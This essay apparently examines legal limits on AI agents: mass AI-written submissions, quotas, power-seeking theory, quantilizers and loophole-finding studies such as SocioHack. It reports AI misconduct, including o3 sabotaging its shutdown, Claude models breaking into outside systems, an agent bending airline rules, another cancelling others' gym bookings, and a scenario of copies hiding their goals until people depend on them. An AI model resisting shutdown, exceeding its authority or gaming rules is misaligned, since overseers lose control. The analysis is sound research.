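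Willison (2026) reports in *The pressure* that by May, curl was receiving more than one report a day, nearly all of them detailed and credible, and Stenberg's wife had begun to worry about his hours. At April's confirmation rate, curl would have gone from learning of one real flaw every ten weeks to one a week. That is very good for everyone who uses the program, but it also means that filtering out every bad report would not solve Stenberg's workload problem.

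### People who could not afford to complain

Many of these new filings come from people who already had a right but couldn't use it. The title of TechRadar's *‘Everyone's got a free lawyer’* sums up the appeal. A tenant who can't afford a solicitor can now get a competent letter about the damp in her bedroom, and a migrant who reads English slowly can understand a benefits form. Schmitz and colleagues note that some governments knowingly tolerate, or deliberately maintain, procedures difficult enough to keep claims down. A benefits office that budgeted for only half of eligible people to apply has little standing to complain when agents help the rest apply.

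The evidence from courts is less encouraging. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) compared complaints by self-represented plaintiffs that showed signs of AI drafting with others from the same period. The AI-flagged complaints cited more law and came more often from apparent first-time filers, so a few serial litigants do not explain them. But courts dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the rest, and the plaintiffs who filed them were no more likely to win. Self-represented plaintiffs already lost 96% of the time between 1998 and 2017, according to ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*.

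Perhaps AI writes bad complaints, or perhaps it helps people bring weak cases that no lawyer would have taken. Either way, access to the courts has improved much faster than the chance of winning. Cohen-Sasson also finds that the growth does not closely track the poorer groups who most need legal help.

The argument from access is strong when many people each use a right once, but much weaker when one person uses it twenty times. If 500 residents who had never written to the council each send a letter, the council learns what 500 people think, which is worth 12.5 days of reading. If each resident sends twenty, the council learns very little more from the other 9,500 letters.

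The legal scholar Ryan Abbott offers a way to write rules that respect this difference. In *The Reasonable Robot* (2020), he argues that the law should not discriminate between human and AI behaviour when they do the same job. For example, American employers pay payroll taxes on workers but not on machines, so a firm may automate a job even if the machine does it no better. If a self-driving car is safer than a human driver, holding its maker to a stricter standard of liability than the driver may keep people in more dangerous human-driven cars. Abbott argues that unequal rules distort people's choices about when to use machines, not that machines deserve rights.

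On this view the council should set the same limit on letters for everyone, whether or not software drafted them. That is also easier to enforce than a ban on AI. Raskin and colleagues found that only 14% of the people whose requests maintainers marked as slop had disclosed using AI. A limit of one objection per person hardly affects someone who writes by hand, so a neutral rule can still prevent mass submissions.

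Abbott's principle of neutrality fits the ordinary-person limit less well in other cases. If software met the standard required of a human pharmacist, neutrality would be a reason to license it, but the limit would not allow that.

### Quotas and the counting of agents

In June 2026 GitHub (2026), the company that hosts most open-source projects, began letting maintainers cap how many pull requests an outsider can have open in a project at once. Someone who reaches the cap must close a request, or get one accepted, before opening another. Requests from a user's AI agent count towards that user's cap, and maintainers can exempt people they trust. Contributors therefore have to choose their best work before a maintainer reviews any of it.

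In the planning example, a quota of one letter per resident cuts the reading from 250 days to 12.5. Open-source maintainers will probably gain much less. The 1,786 slop requests that Raskin and colleagues found came from 1,074 people, most of whom had sent only one. Limiting each person to one such request over the whole two years would have stopped at most 712 of them, or 40%. The rest would have got through because any per-person quota still allows each person's first request. GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* acknowledges that a cap in one project also doesn't stop a contributor from sending requests to hundreds of others.

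A quota also doesn't limit how long each submission is, and rules that do can disadvantage some people. In April 2026 the Irish body that hears appeals about environmental information stopped accepting them by email, after receiving long AI-written submissions full of errors. People must now use the post or a web form with a word limit, according to TheStory.ie's *Commissioner for Environmental Information stops accepting appeals through email* (2026). Staff worried about applicants who were not "tech savvy". A word limit also hurts people who have a complicated case and no training in how to shorten it.

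AI agents are a bad unit for a quota. As Yonathan Arbel and co-authors explain in *How to Count AIs* (2026), agents have no bodies, and they can copy themselves, split a task, merge again or vanish. If the council allowed one letter per agent, a resident could start twenty agents and send twenty letters. If it allowed one per model, thousands of strangers who used the same model would have to share a letter.

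Arbel and co-authors distinguish a "thin" identity, which ties each action to the human or company behind it, from a "thick" one, which would identify an AI system as a lasting unit with its own goals. A quota needs only the thin kind, so GitHub was sensible to count an agent's requests against the user. Companies are harder to limit, because a developer who wants thirty letters in favour of the flats can register thirty companies. The council could address this by accepting objections and letters of support only from humans, with a separate rule for nearby businesses.

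### Proof that a real person is involved

A quota per person fails if one person can pretend to be many. Schmitz and colleagues therefore recommend that governments connect their most exposed services to digital identity systems, which more than 100 jurisdictions already have. A benefits office could then automatically enforce a limit on each claimant and fill in details it already holds.

Showing official identification to every website would give up a lot of privacy. Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and many co-authors proposed an alternative in *Personhood Credentials* (2024). An issuer checks that someone is a real person who does not already have one of its credentials, then gives her a cryptographic one. It lets her prove to a website that she is a person without revealing who she is. The website can tell if she opens a second account, but it can't link her to her accounts on other sites. Her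 agent could present the credential when it acts for her.

A check like this would have stopped most of the bots in the vaping consultation. It would do almost nothing for federal courts, which already know who is suing. It would also burden people without passports, smartphones or a fixed address, who often have the most reason to write to the government. And credentials are easy to misuse, since a student short of money may rent hers to a lobbying firm. But the firm would still have to find and pay a real person for each extra letter, which is much harder than running a program 10,000 times.

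### Fees and delays

A fee restores some of the deterrent that software removed. With a fee f, the resident writes only when pB > c + f. At £5 a letter, she would still send her first, which was worth £10 to her. If each further letter adds less than the last, she will stop after a few. A council could also refund the fee when a letter raised a relevant point.

Fees are quick to introduce, and Australia has considered bringing them back for freedom-of-information requests. Their main fault is that they deter poor people more than rich ones. A £5 fee per letter may stop a pensioner from writing at all, while a developer who stands to make £2 million from a block of flats would gladly pay £50,000 for 10,000 letters of support, if he could find people to sign them. In many places it is also illegal to charge people for applying for welfare.

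Fees don't always work either. Shah and Levy note that self-represented suits increased even though filing one in a federal court costs $405, about twice the usual charge in state courts. Courts can waive the fee for people who can't afford it, as they should, but waivers make the fee a weaker barrier. The Irish appeals body charges €50 and has seen no sign of automated appeals, perhaps because the fee keeps numbers down. It still received submissions so long that staff feared missing their point.

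Stock exchanges have more experience with deliberate delays. IEX, an American exchange, sends incoming orders through 38 miles of coiled cable, which delays them by 350 millionths of a second. Traders with the fastest connections could otherwise see a price change on another exchange and trade on IEX at the old price. The delay gives IEX time to update certain orders first. An ordinary investor can't notice it, so it burdens almost entirely people whose business depends on being fastest, and they can avoid it by trading somewhere else. In 2015, the economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed a more thorough change, in which exchanges would collect orders and match them in frequent auctions, so that being a microsecond faster would seldom matter.

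Delays help when the trouble comes from a race, or from programs reacting to each other before anyone can step in, but they don't shorten a queue. If the council held every letter for a week, the same 10,000 would arrive a week later. And a tenant facing eviction tomorrow could lose her home if a court held filings for a week. Chesterman likewise doubts that trading pauses are a model for all the problems of speed.

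In *Speed Limit* (Critical Legal Thinking, 2025), Nathan Moore thinks that regulators can't win a race against AI, and asks whether slower, firmer law, including bans on certain algorithms, might do better. A ban could work for a trading program that nobody can run safely, but it is hard to apply to planning letters, because the program that helped a resident write her first letter also writes the twentieth.

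### Using software to read the letters

The council could read the letters faster instead of restricting residents. In a quarter of the cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected, governments had responded to the extra work by introducing AI tools. A model could sort 10,000 letters into perhaps thirty arguments in an afternoon, and an officer could then read a few examples of each. This places no burden on the people who write and, unlike a quota, works just as well on long letters.

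Software that sorts letters may mishandle an unusual one. A resident who remembers that a stream runs under the car park may mention it once, in the middle of a page about parking, and the program may file her letter under parking. A sender could also hide instructions in a letter to influence how the program sorts it. The officer would need to check a random sample of the original letters. She would also need to make the decision herself, or programs will be writing letters for other programs to answer, and people will gradually lose influence over the result.

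Even with such tools, the council should keep a limit of one objection per resident, with an exception for anyone who has new evidence. Stenberg can't set such a limit at curl, because a second report from the same person may describe a different flaw, and somebody has to check it before an attacker finds the flaw.

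## Whether the limit constrains power-seeking

The agents that flooded the planning office did only what residents had asked of them, but many AI researchers worry more about power-seeking, in which an agent acquires money, influence or other resources because they help with almost any goal. The ordinary-person limit would forbid an agent to gain resources unlawfully, for example by robbing a bank, but would let it pursue them by lawful means, such as trying to buy the bank for its principal. The protection it offers therefore depends on how much of the danger comes from unlawful acts.

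### Why many goals reward power

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) defines the dangerous kind of power-seeking as an AI system's active efforts to gain and keep power in ways its designers didn't intend, because of problems with its objectives. Carlsmith imagines a system that runs an electricity grid and, in certain storms, wrongly sends all the electricity to one of two towns. This does harm but isn't power-seeking, though it would become so if the system hacked into other computers to work out how to serve that town better, or resisted engineers who tried to take it off the grid.

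Carlsmith suggests thinking of power as the number of options an agent has. Whatever the agent's goal, having more options makes it more likely that one of them will help achieve it. OpenAI saw a simple version of this when it trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated room. It rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them, but both teams learned to take control of the movable blocks and ramps because this helped them win.

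Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, put the argument into mathematics. They model the world as a set of states, and the agent moves between states by choosing actions. A goal is a reward function R, which gives each state a number. They define the power of a state s as

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)]

- γ (gamma) is the discount rate, between 0 and 1. A reward one step away counts γ times as much as a reward now, and a reward two steps away counts γ² times as much, so a patient agent has a γ close to 1.
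- V*(s) is the total discounted reward that the agent can collect, starting from s, if it follows the best possible plan for its goal.
- R(s) is the reward for being in s already. The formula subtracts it because the agent gets it whatever it does next.
- E is the average over all the goals the agent might have, weighted by how likely each one is.
- (1 − γ)/γ rescales the total, which would otherwise grow without limit as γ approached 1. If the best plan for every goal earns a reward of r at every later step, POWER is exactly r.

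Taking actions away from an agent cannot raise its POWER. V*(s) is a maximum over every plan the agent could follow, and removing plans cannot raise a maximum. This is true for each goal, so it is also true of the average over goals. An ordinary-person limit that actually removed the unlawful actions would therefore lower the agent's POWER or leave it unchanged.

The proof assumes that the rest of the world stays the same, which may not be realistic. People are likely to trust an agent with more of their affairs once they know it can't empty their accounts. An agent under an effective limit could end up with more influence than one without a limit, because more people would be willing to employ it.

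### Stopping or gathering resources

An agent with less power to gain may still seek whatever power remains. Suppose an agent that helps run a shop has finished its task and can either stop or gather more resources. Stopping leads to one outcome. Gathering resources lets it choose among five outcomes: opening a second shop, buying out a rival, funding a campaign for lower business rates, stealing the rival's customer records or blackmailing a supplier. The last two are unlawful.

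If we know nothing about the agent's goal, we might draw a reward for each of the six outcomes independently from the same continuous distribution. Each outcome is then equally likely to have the highest reward. Five of the six require gathering resources, so gathering is best with probability 5/6. If the limit removes the two unlawful outcomes, three of the remaining four still require gathering resources, and the probability falls only to 3/4.

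If gathering leads to n lawful outcomes, it is best with probability n/(n + 1). Even if gathering led to 100 outcomes and the law forbade 90 of them, it would still be best with probability 10/11, down from 100/101.

POWER falls in the same way. If the rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the highest of n rewards averages n/(n + 1). Removing the unlawful outcomes lowers the POWER of having gathered resources from 5/6 to 3/4, while the POWER of having stopped stays at 1/2.

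Turner and Tadepalli found the same fraction in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). In a small maze with one shutdown state and three other places where an agent could stay permanently, they shuffled the rewards among the states in every possible way. For at least three quarters of the shuffles, a patient agent did best by avoiding shutdown. The earlier paper had proved only that this holds for at least half.

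These probabilities measure how often gathering resources is attractive, not how much harm it does. A shop's agent that can no longer steal or blackmail is less dangerous, even if it is almost as likely to seek more resources. The limit can therefore be worth having although it leaves power attractive.

### Whether the theorems predict anything

The calculation depends on how one counts outcomes, which is one of Thorstad's (2026) criticisms in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can move between but never leave. If the agent's shutdown state had ten versions, each with the agent counting a different flock of sheep, stopping would lead to ten outcomes and lawful gathering to three. Stopping would then be best with probability 10/13. Either designers could make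 agents safe by adding enough versions of shutdown, or a clever agent would see that the ten versions were much the same. Thorstad prefers the second answer, but points out that accepting it means one can no longer conclude much from counting states.

Thorstad also thinks the theorems support the wrong conclusion, because showing that an agent would avoid being switched off falls far short of showing that it would take power from humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. To predict a catastrophe, one has to show that agents would want power enough to accept a catastrophe to get it.

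The third criticism is that shuffling an agent's rewards can produce goals the agent was never likely to have. Thorstad would much rather help an old woman across the road than rob her. Swapping those two values gives a person who prefers robbery, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad could easily have been that person. Similarly, developers train an AI agent, imperfectly, towards goals they want rather than choosing its goals at random, so the share of possible goals that reward power may be a poor guide to the share of real agents that seek it.

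This is the strongest of the three criticisms, and it means that nobody should read 3/4 as a forecast. Thorstad's evidence about how well training works is weaker. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused, giving sensible moral reasons. But as Carlsmith had already argued, the difficulty is getting a system to pursue what people want, because it may understand what they want without pursuing it. *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, an article by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, cites tests in which o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, tried to sabotage its own shutdown, sometimes even after testers had told it to allow it. The charity calls this kind of evidence suggestive but far from definitive.

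In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) partly defends the theory in reply to an earlier draft by Thorstad and to the philosopher Dmitri Gallow. Tarsney argues that an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely to take one path than another if the first keeps open everything the second does and something more. This applies to survival, because an agent that survives can usually do nothing and get roughly the same result as if it had been destroyed. It also applies to free information, which an agent can always ignore.

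Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no general ranking of options by power can predict all such choices. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. The first path lets the agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other three at 1/3 each. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. An agent that dislikes only one outcome should take the first path, to avoid that outcome for certain. An agent that likes only one outcome should take the second, to get a 1/2 chance of it instead of 1/3. No ranking of the two paths by power would predict both choices.

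Absolute or near-absolute power is the exception, because an agent that can bring about any outcome will do well whatever its goal. Tarsney expects the theory to predict much more about agents with a good chance of gaining such power than about agents in a crowded world, where seeking power is risky and means giving up other things.

That makes the ordinary-person limit easier to defend than it seems from the 3/4 calculation. No private citizen can lawfully obtain anything like absolute power by commanding an army or suspending an election. If governments enforce the limit well enough to keep such power out of reach, the remaining choices are mostly the mixed kind, in which an agent may find that more power isn't worth the trouble. The defence fails if an agent can eventually gain comparable power by lawful means.

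### What the limit blocks and what it leaves

Most forms of power have both lawful and unlawful sources.

| What the agent gains | Routes the limit blocks | Routes the limit leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Theft, fraud, extortion | Earning, trading, accepting gifts |
| Computing power | Breaking into other people's servers | Renting or buying servers |
| Other people's work | Threats and blackmail | Hiring and persuading |
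| Political influence | Bribery, using the police or army | Lobbying, campaigning, donating |
| Control of organisations | Forged documents, intimidation | Founding companies, buying shares |

Several of Carlsmith's examples of power-seeking can be lawful, such as acquiring money and computing power, causing people to do things, and making them more reliant on the system. Carlsmith counts these as power-seeking only where the designers didn't intend them, which suggests that the principal's instructions matter more here than the ordinary-person limit. For example, if a shopkeeper asks her agent to do the accounts and it rents twice as many servers as it needs, just in case, it exceeds its authority even though an ordinary person is allowed to rent those servers.

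An early case shows that an agent can attract money without much ability. In 2024 Andy Ayrey, a researcher in New Zealand, ran a chatbot called Truth Terminal, which posted crude jokes and an invented religion on the social network X. The investor Marc Andreessen sent it a $50,000 bitcoin grant. That October a stranger created a cryptocurrency, Goatseus Maximus, based on the bot's jokes, and people sent the bot some of the coins. The bot promoted the coins, their price rose sharply, and the bot's holdings passed a million dollars. Journalists and cryptocurrency traders called it the first AI agent millionaire.

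Calling the AI a millionaire was an overstatement. Ayrey controlled the wallet and helped choose the posts, and software can't own property, so the legal millionaire was a person. The ordinary-person limit would have done little to prevent the windfall, because a citizen may accept gifts from strangers and, subject to the rules on promoting investments, make jokes about a coin.

Human ownership is a useful safeguard because it means there is someone who can be sued or taxed, but it may not be permanent. In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014), the law professor Shawn Bayern argued that American company law already lets someone set up a company, put software in charge of its decisions and then leave it with no human members. Courts might well refuse to recognise such a company. If they recognised it, software could in effect hold property without having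 an owner who receives its profits.

An agent can also become very powerful through lawful growth if nothing interrupts it. An agent that doubled £1,000 every year would have about a billion pounds after twenty years. 80,000 Hours describes a faster route, in which companies run hundreds of millions of copies of a system that can do human-level work. The copies earn money, do research and make better use of computing power so that more of them can run. They wait until people depend on them before doing anything that would cause alarm. The early stages could be entirely lawful, and each copy could keep to an ordinary person's powers throughout. Locke's warning about one man who commands 100,000 others applies here, though the copies would act together because they share a goal, not because someone commands them.

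A drafter also has to decide whether the limit lets an agent resist being switched off. People may use force in self-defence, so if agents could do whatever people may do, an agent might seem entitled to resist. The this-user reading avoids this problem because it allows the agent to act only in its user's affairs, and agency law lets a principal end her agent's authority at any time.

### Options and motives

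In a later essay, Carlsmith distinguishes two ways to prevent harmful power-seeking. "Option control" changes what an agent can do and what would happen if it tried. "Motivation control" changes what it is trying to achieve or how willing it is to use certain methods. Societies use both on people. They lock up valuables and punish thieves, and they teach children that stealing is wrong.

Carlsmith compares an agent's best plan for seizing power with the best plan it has that doesn't involve seizing power. In a simple version, let p be the chance that the first plan succeeds, S the value of success to the agent, F the value of failure and N the value of the second plan. The agent has reason to seize power when

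pS + (1 − p)F > N.

Suppose S is 100, F is −20 and N is 5. With a 10% chance of success, the left side is 10 − 18 = −8, which is less than N, so the agent does better to behave. With a 30% chance, it is 30 − 14 = 16, which is more than N, so seizing power looks worthwhile. Better security would lower p, the chance of success. Training could lower S by making the agent care less about what it could do with power or object more to breaking the law to get it.

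Raising N would also work. If the agent's lawful plan were worth 20, it would have no reason to seize power even with a 30% chance of success. This supports leaving some lawful routes open, since an agent that can earn the money for its project has less reason to steal it. If the limit were so strict that the agent could do hardly any task lawfully, breaking the limit might become more attractive.

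The ordinary-person limit determines what an agent is entitled to do, so on its own it is neither option control nor motivation control. An agent may be able to do much more than it is entitled to. During tests disclosed in 2026, for example, Anthropic's Claude models broke into real outside systems. The limit becomes option control when somebody withholds the passwords, payment cards and official posts that an ordinary person wouldn't have, and motivation control when a developer trains the agent to refuse unlawful acts, as in law-following AI.

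Training an agent to respect the law restrains it less as it gets more capable. Carlsmith notes that a system able to take over the world in many ways could probably find one that didn't conflict with its inhibitions. For a law-abiding agent, that would be a lawful way, or at least one that no law yet prohibited.

### What people may do and what they would probably do

An agent could instead limit itself to what ordinary people usually do. Justice O'Connor applied a similar test in the helicopter case when she asked how often people flew as low as the police had.

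Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) developed a similar design called a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantilizer starts with a distribution of actions, which might reflect how likely a person is to take each one. It ranks the actions by how well they serve its goal, keeps the best fraction q of the distribution, and chooses at random from that fraction. With q = 0.01, it picks from the best 1% of the things a person might do.

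Let D(a) be the probability that a person takes action a. The quantilizer takes a with probability at most D(a)/q, because it only discards some actions and scales up the probabilities of the rest. Its expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of a person choosing in the ordinary way, or 100 times when q = 0.01. This bound holds even if nobody knows which actions are harmful.

Suppose a shopkeeper asks an AI agent to increase sales, and one person in 10,000 given that task would try to buy every rival shop in the county. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would try this at most 1 time in 100. An agent under the ordinary-person limit could try it every time, because buying shops is lawful. The quantilizer is much better at avoiding strange plans for gaining power because few people would try them.

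The quantilizer is worse at avoiding common wrongdoing. If one person in 500 would post fake reviews of the shop, and fake reviews raise sales, it might post them up to one time in five. The two designs work better together. A developer could first remove unlawful actions from the distribution, then let the agent choose from the best 1% of the rest.

The guarantee weakens when the agent makes many separate choices. MIRI says ordinary quantilizers behave badly in repeated games. Over n separately chosen steps, a harmful sequence can become up to (1/q)^n times as likely as it would be for a person. With q = 0.01, that is 10,000 times for two steps and a million times for three. Suppose a plan has three steps, and a person would independently choose each one with a probability of one in 100. A person would carry out the whole plan once in a million times, but the quantilizer could carry it out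 every time.

The bound stays at 100 if the total harm is just the sum of the harm from each step. But accumulating power is dangerous mainly because the steps build on each other. Borrowing money, buying a newspaper and backing a candidate may each be harmless but together give someone control of a town. The agent could restore the bound of 100 by choosing an entire plan at once. Its developer would then need to estimate how likely people are to adopt each complete plan, which is much harder than estimating how likely they are to take a single step.

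Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilizers on three simple video games. In one, a pinball player could score heavily by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which Carey treated as cheating. Agents trained purely to maximise the stated score exploited flaws like this in all three games, and the quantilizers did better at what the designer intended. Compared with agents that simply copied human players, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better in a game about hopping, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two games.

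The guarantee also assumes that an action's unseen effects can't be hugely beneficial. *When to use quantilization*, a post that sets out Carey's theory more informally, argues that only plain imitation is safe if unseen effects can be very large in both directions. Ordinary human actions may have hidden benefits that balance their hidden harms, and a quantilizer might multiply the harms while losing the benefits. The post's author thinks it is still unclear whether important real tasks meet the assumption.

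Choosing q is hard too. It must be small enough for the agent to do much better than the people it imitates, but a tiny q removes most of the protection. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to taking a random apple from a big heap with one rotten apple, which is very likely to be safe. But it also raises the questions of how to estimate the expected error and how much risk is acceptable.

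The harm bound is relative to human behaviour, so the total risk also depends on how many agents there are. If one person in a billion would do something catastrophic in a given situation, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 might do it once in ten million cases. A company that ran the agent in ten million such cases could expect one catastrophe.

### Losing influence lawfully

People could lose power even if no agent sought it. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and co-authors argue that economies and governments have served people partly because they needed people. Employers need workers, and governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies. If AI does these jobs more cheaply, employers and ministries each have a good reason to use it, and ordinary people gradually lose the bargaining power that came from being needed.

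The ordinary-person limit would slow one part of this process, because a government that wanted to act against its citizens would still need willing human officials. But companies could still replace their staff with agents that do lawful work, and a government that got most of its revenue from those companies might pay less attention to voters. A legislature could also lawfully abolish the limit.

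One remedy is to give every citizen a loyal agent. The paper by Kulveit and co-authors recommends developing such agents, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has called them one of the best approaches. But Kulveit (2025) points out in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* that companies and governments would have agents too, and could spend more on them. Today a person who sues a large company may face a better legal team, but both sides still rely on human brains, and sometimes the individual outwits the company. Kulveit expects that a cheap personal agent would lose to an expensive corporate one.

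Companies might also gain more than individuals from using AI agents. Human brains are suited to managing one person's life, but running a corporation means dividing the thinking among many employees, who misunderstand each other. Agents that share information could remove much of that difficulty. Even if the law gave everyone equally capable agents, a company's agents would all work towards the same goal, while the agents of a thousand residents would each follow different instructions.

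One reply is that a better agent doesn't always have much of an advantage. If the council's policy plainly forbids the developer's extra two storeys, a cheap agent can point that out and an expensive one can't refute it. The advantage probably matters more in a negotiation, where each side gains from guessing what the other will accept. Kulveit concedes that nobody has a good theory of how differences in ability affect such bargains, and says that experiments on the question had nearly stopped for lack of money.

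Agents could also help people coordinate. The 500 residents who object to the flats could have their agents agree on one expert report and divide the cost, which would have taken volunteers months of meetings. Kulveit favours developing this kind of ability but doubts it will be enough, and thinks people also need something like a state committed to preserving their power. That seems right, since agents can help residents use their votes but can't ensure that the votes affect decisions. Kulveit still thinks it is better for people to have agents than to leave them only to companies and governments.

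### Limiting capability instead

According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed on 30 November 2026 that AI laboratories agree on how far their systems may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. This different sort of limit would restrict what an agent can do, whoever authorises it.

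Limiting an agent's capability is a more direct remedy for the lawful accumulation of power than the ordinary-person limit, which would give the same permissions to a mediocre agent and to one that could outwit any human negotiator. An agent that trades and persuades only slightly better than a person will find it hard to get rich or win over a parliament, even if the law permits it to try. A capability limit also lowers p in Carlsmith's comparison for methods that nobody has thought to prohibit.

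Capability is hard to measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of ten is, on average, as unsure about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that using it would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Such training could improve an agent's planning without improving its perplexity score.

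It is easier to check whether an agent has signed a contract or entered a bank account than to measure how capable it is. A capability limit would also prevent more useful work, because the ability that makes an agent good at acquiring companies may make it good at finding new medicines. And it wouldn't stop a government from putting a modestly capable agent in charge of issuing fines, which the ordinary-person limit forbids.

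Neither limit works well against large numbers of agents. A rich principal could run a million agents, each no better than a competent human trader and doing only what a private person may do. A legislature worried about this would need to limit how much one principal's agents could control in total, as some countries limit how many newspapers or television stations one owner may have.

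## Lawful strategies that defeat the purpose of a rule

Suppose a country's law bars anyone from owning more than three local newspapers. An investor who already owns three asks her AI agent to get her a fourth. The agent reads the law, finds that it defines an "owner" as anyone with at least half the shares, and buys her 49%. It then lends her cousin the money to buy the rest, under a loan agreement that lets her choose the editor. Any citizen could lawfully take each of these steps, so an agent limited to the powers of a citizen could still carry out the plan, even though the plan defeats the purpose of the law.

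People have always looked for gaps between a rule's wording and its purpose, but the search is slow and expensive. *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) describes 36 known American tax-avoidance strategies in full. Each took a specialist at least nine hours to construct and check, and many lawyers who do this work charge over $1,000 an hour. Most taxpayers never pay for it, and the legislators who wrote the tax code could rely on that.

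In *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021), the security technologist Bruce Schneier imagines giving an AI the world's financial data and laws, along with the goal of "maximum profit legally". He expects it to find many new loopholes, including some too complicated for people to notice. He thought the ambiguity of legal language would limit such systems, because computers needed formal rules. Language models work from the text itself, so this ambiguity no longer offers much protection.

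Blair-Stanek and his co-authors gave two models from 2024 the relevant law and a client's circumstances and goals. An expert judged that 11 of the 36 strategies from OpenAI's o1-preview would work, and 7 of the 36 from Anthropic's Claude 3.5. One of o1-preview's strategies, which appears to be new, uses a pooled fund that a bank runs for its trust customers. The fund buys two contracts, one of which gains whatever the other loses, say $1 million. While the taxpayer holds 90% of the fund, the fund sells the losing contract, which gives him a $900,000 loss. Other members then put in enough money to reduce his share to 10%, and the fund sells the winning contract, which gives him a $100,000 gain. He reports a net loss of $800,000, though the fund broke even.

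Models also exploit loopholes that nobody asked them to look for. The system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 Anthropic model, describes a test in which the model handled customer service for a simulated airline that prohibited changes to its cheapest tickets. When customers needed to change flights, one after a death in the family, the model cancelled their tickets and booked new ones, or upgraded the tickets to a class that allowed changes and then changed the flights. An agent can do this for everyone who asks, whereas a sympathetic clerk might do it once for a grieving passenger.

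The ordinary-person limit does stop cruder tricks. *AIs as Modern Genies* (Raghavan and Schneier, 2026) mentions an agent that got its user into a full gym class by cancelling other people's reservations, which no member is entitled to do.

### The SocioHack experiment

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, tested whether a model would learn to find loopholes if training rewarded it only for good results. They built SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated regulatory settings. For 32 historical settings, they took real rules on subjects such as insider trading and bankruptcy and removed the amendments that had closed known loopholes. They planted loopholes in 20 synthetic settings, then had a model rewrite these as 20 more set in fictional worlds, so that knowledge of real institutions would help less.

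The model in training, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B, received the rules, its role and the scoring system, and wrote six plans per round. Nobody told it to look for loopholes. A second model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, identified each plan's actions, predicted their consequences and scored the outcome. A plan that broke a rule got no reward. Any other plan got between 0.5 and 2, depending on whether it beat the best score so far and how it ranked within its group. Training then made the model more likely to write plans like those with above-average rewards.

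After each round, Gemini wrote a new rule, or patch, to close each loophole that a plan had exploited, and added it to the rules for the next round. The model had ten rounds, or 60 plans, in each setting. Three comparison methods had the same number of plans but did not retrain the model.

In the results below, recall is the share of known loopholes that at least one plan exploited, and precision is the share of discovered strategies that matched a known loophole.

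| Method | Historical recall | Historical precision | Synthetic recall | Fictional recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training by reward | 61.25% | 90.85% | 51.95% | 52.10% |
| Writing all the plans at once | 53.75% | 84.34% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| Combining and altering the best plans | 53.44% | 78.73% | 52.39% | 59.49% |
| Repeated prompting with patches | 42.81% | 79.32% | 46.46% | 50.92% |

Training beat simply writing 60 plans by only 7.5 percentage points on the historical rules, and it did worse in the fictional worlds. So the more worrying result is how many loopholes the model found before any training. It may have read about some of the historical loopholes, which were public, but that can't easily explain how it found half of the fictional ones. Training also seems to have taught a general skill, since at its best, a model trained only on the historical settings beat models trained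 directly on the synthetic and fictional ones by more than 15 points.

One of the plans, for buying airline tickets, recommended the "hidden city" trick. A ticket from Boston to Denver with a change in Chicago sometimes costs less than a ticket from Boston to Chicago, so a traveller going to Chicago can buy the Denver ticket and leave the airport in Chicago. The plan advised taking only hand luggage, since a checked bag would go on to Denver, and not linking frequent-flyer accounts to such bookings. It matched nine of the ten countermeasures that Liu and colleagues had listed for airlines.

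The plan is less impressive than its score. It reads like a collection of tips from a travel forum, and a plan that briefly mentions many tricks tends to match many countermeasures. Airlines' contracts commonly prohibit hidden-city travel, so the advice about frequent-flyer accounts is partly about avoiding detection.

Gemini also labelled which strategies matched which amendments. To check these labels, two people independently labelled 100 pairs, half of which Gemini had labelled as matches, and a third person settled their disagreements. Gemini's label agreed with the final human label on 93 pairs. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance (about half the pairs here), was 0.86, where 1 is perfect. In three of the seven errors, Gemini labelled a strategy as a match even though it did what the amendment required.

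In a separate check, people accepted 89.8% of Gemini's judgments about which actions a plan involved. Liu and colleagues also had the Qwen model predict which of two plans Gemini would score higher, and it was right only 53.7% of the time. They take this as evidence that training hadn't merely taught Qwen to write plans that Gemini scores highly. The inference is shaky, because a model can learn to produce high-scoring plans without being able to predict which plans will score higher.

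### Why patching did not end the search

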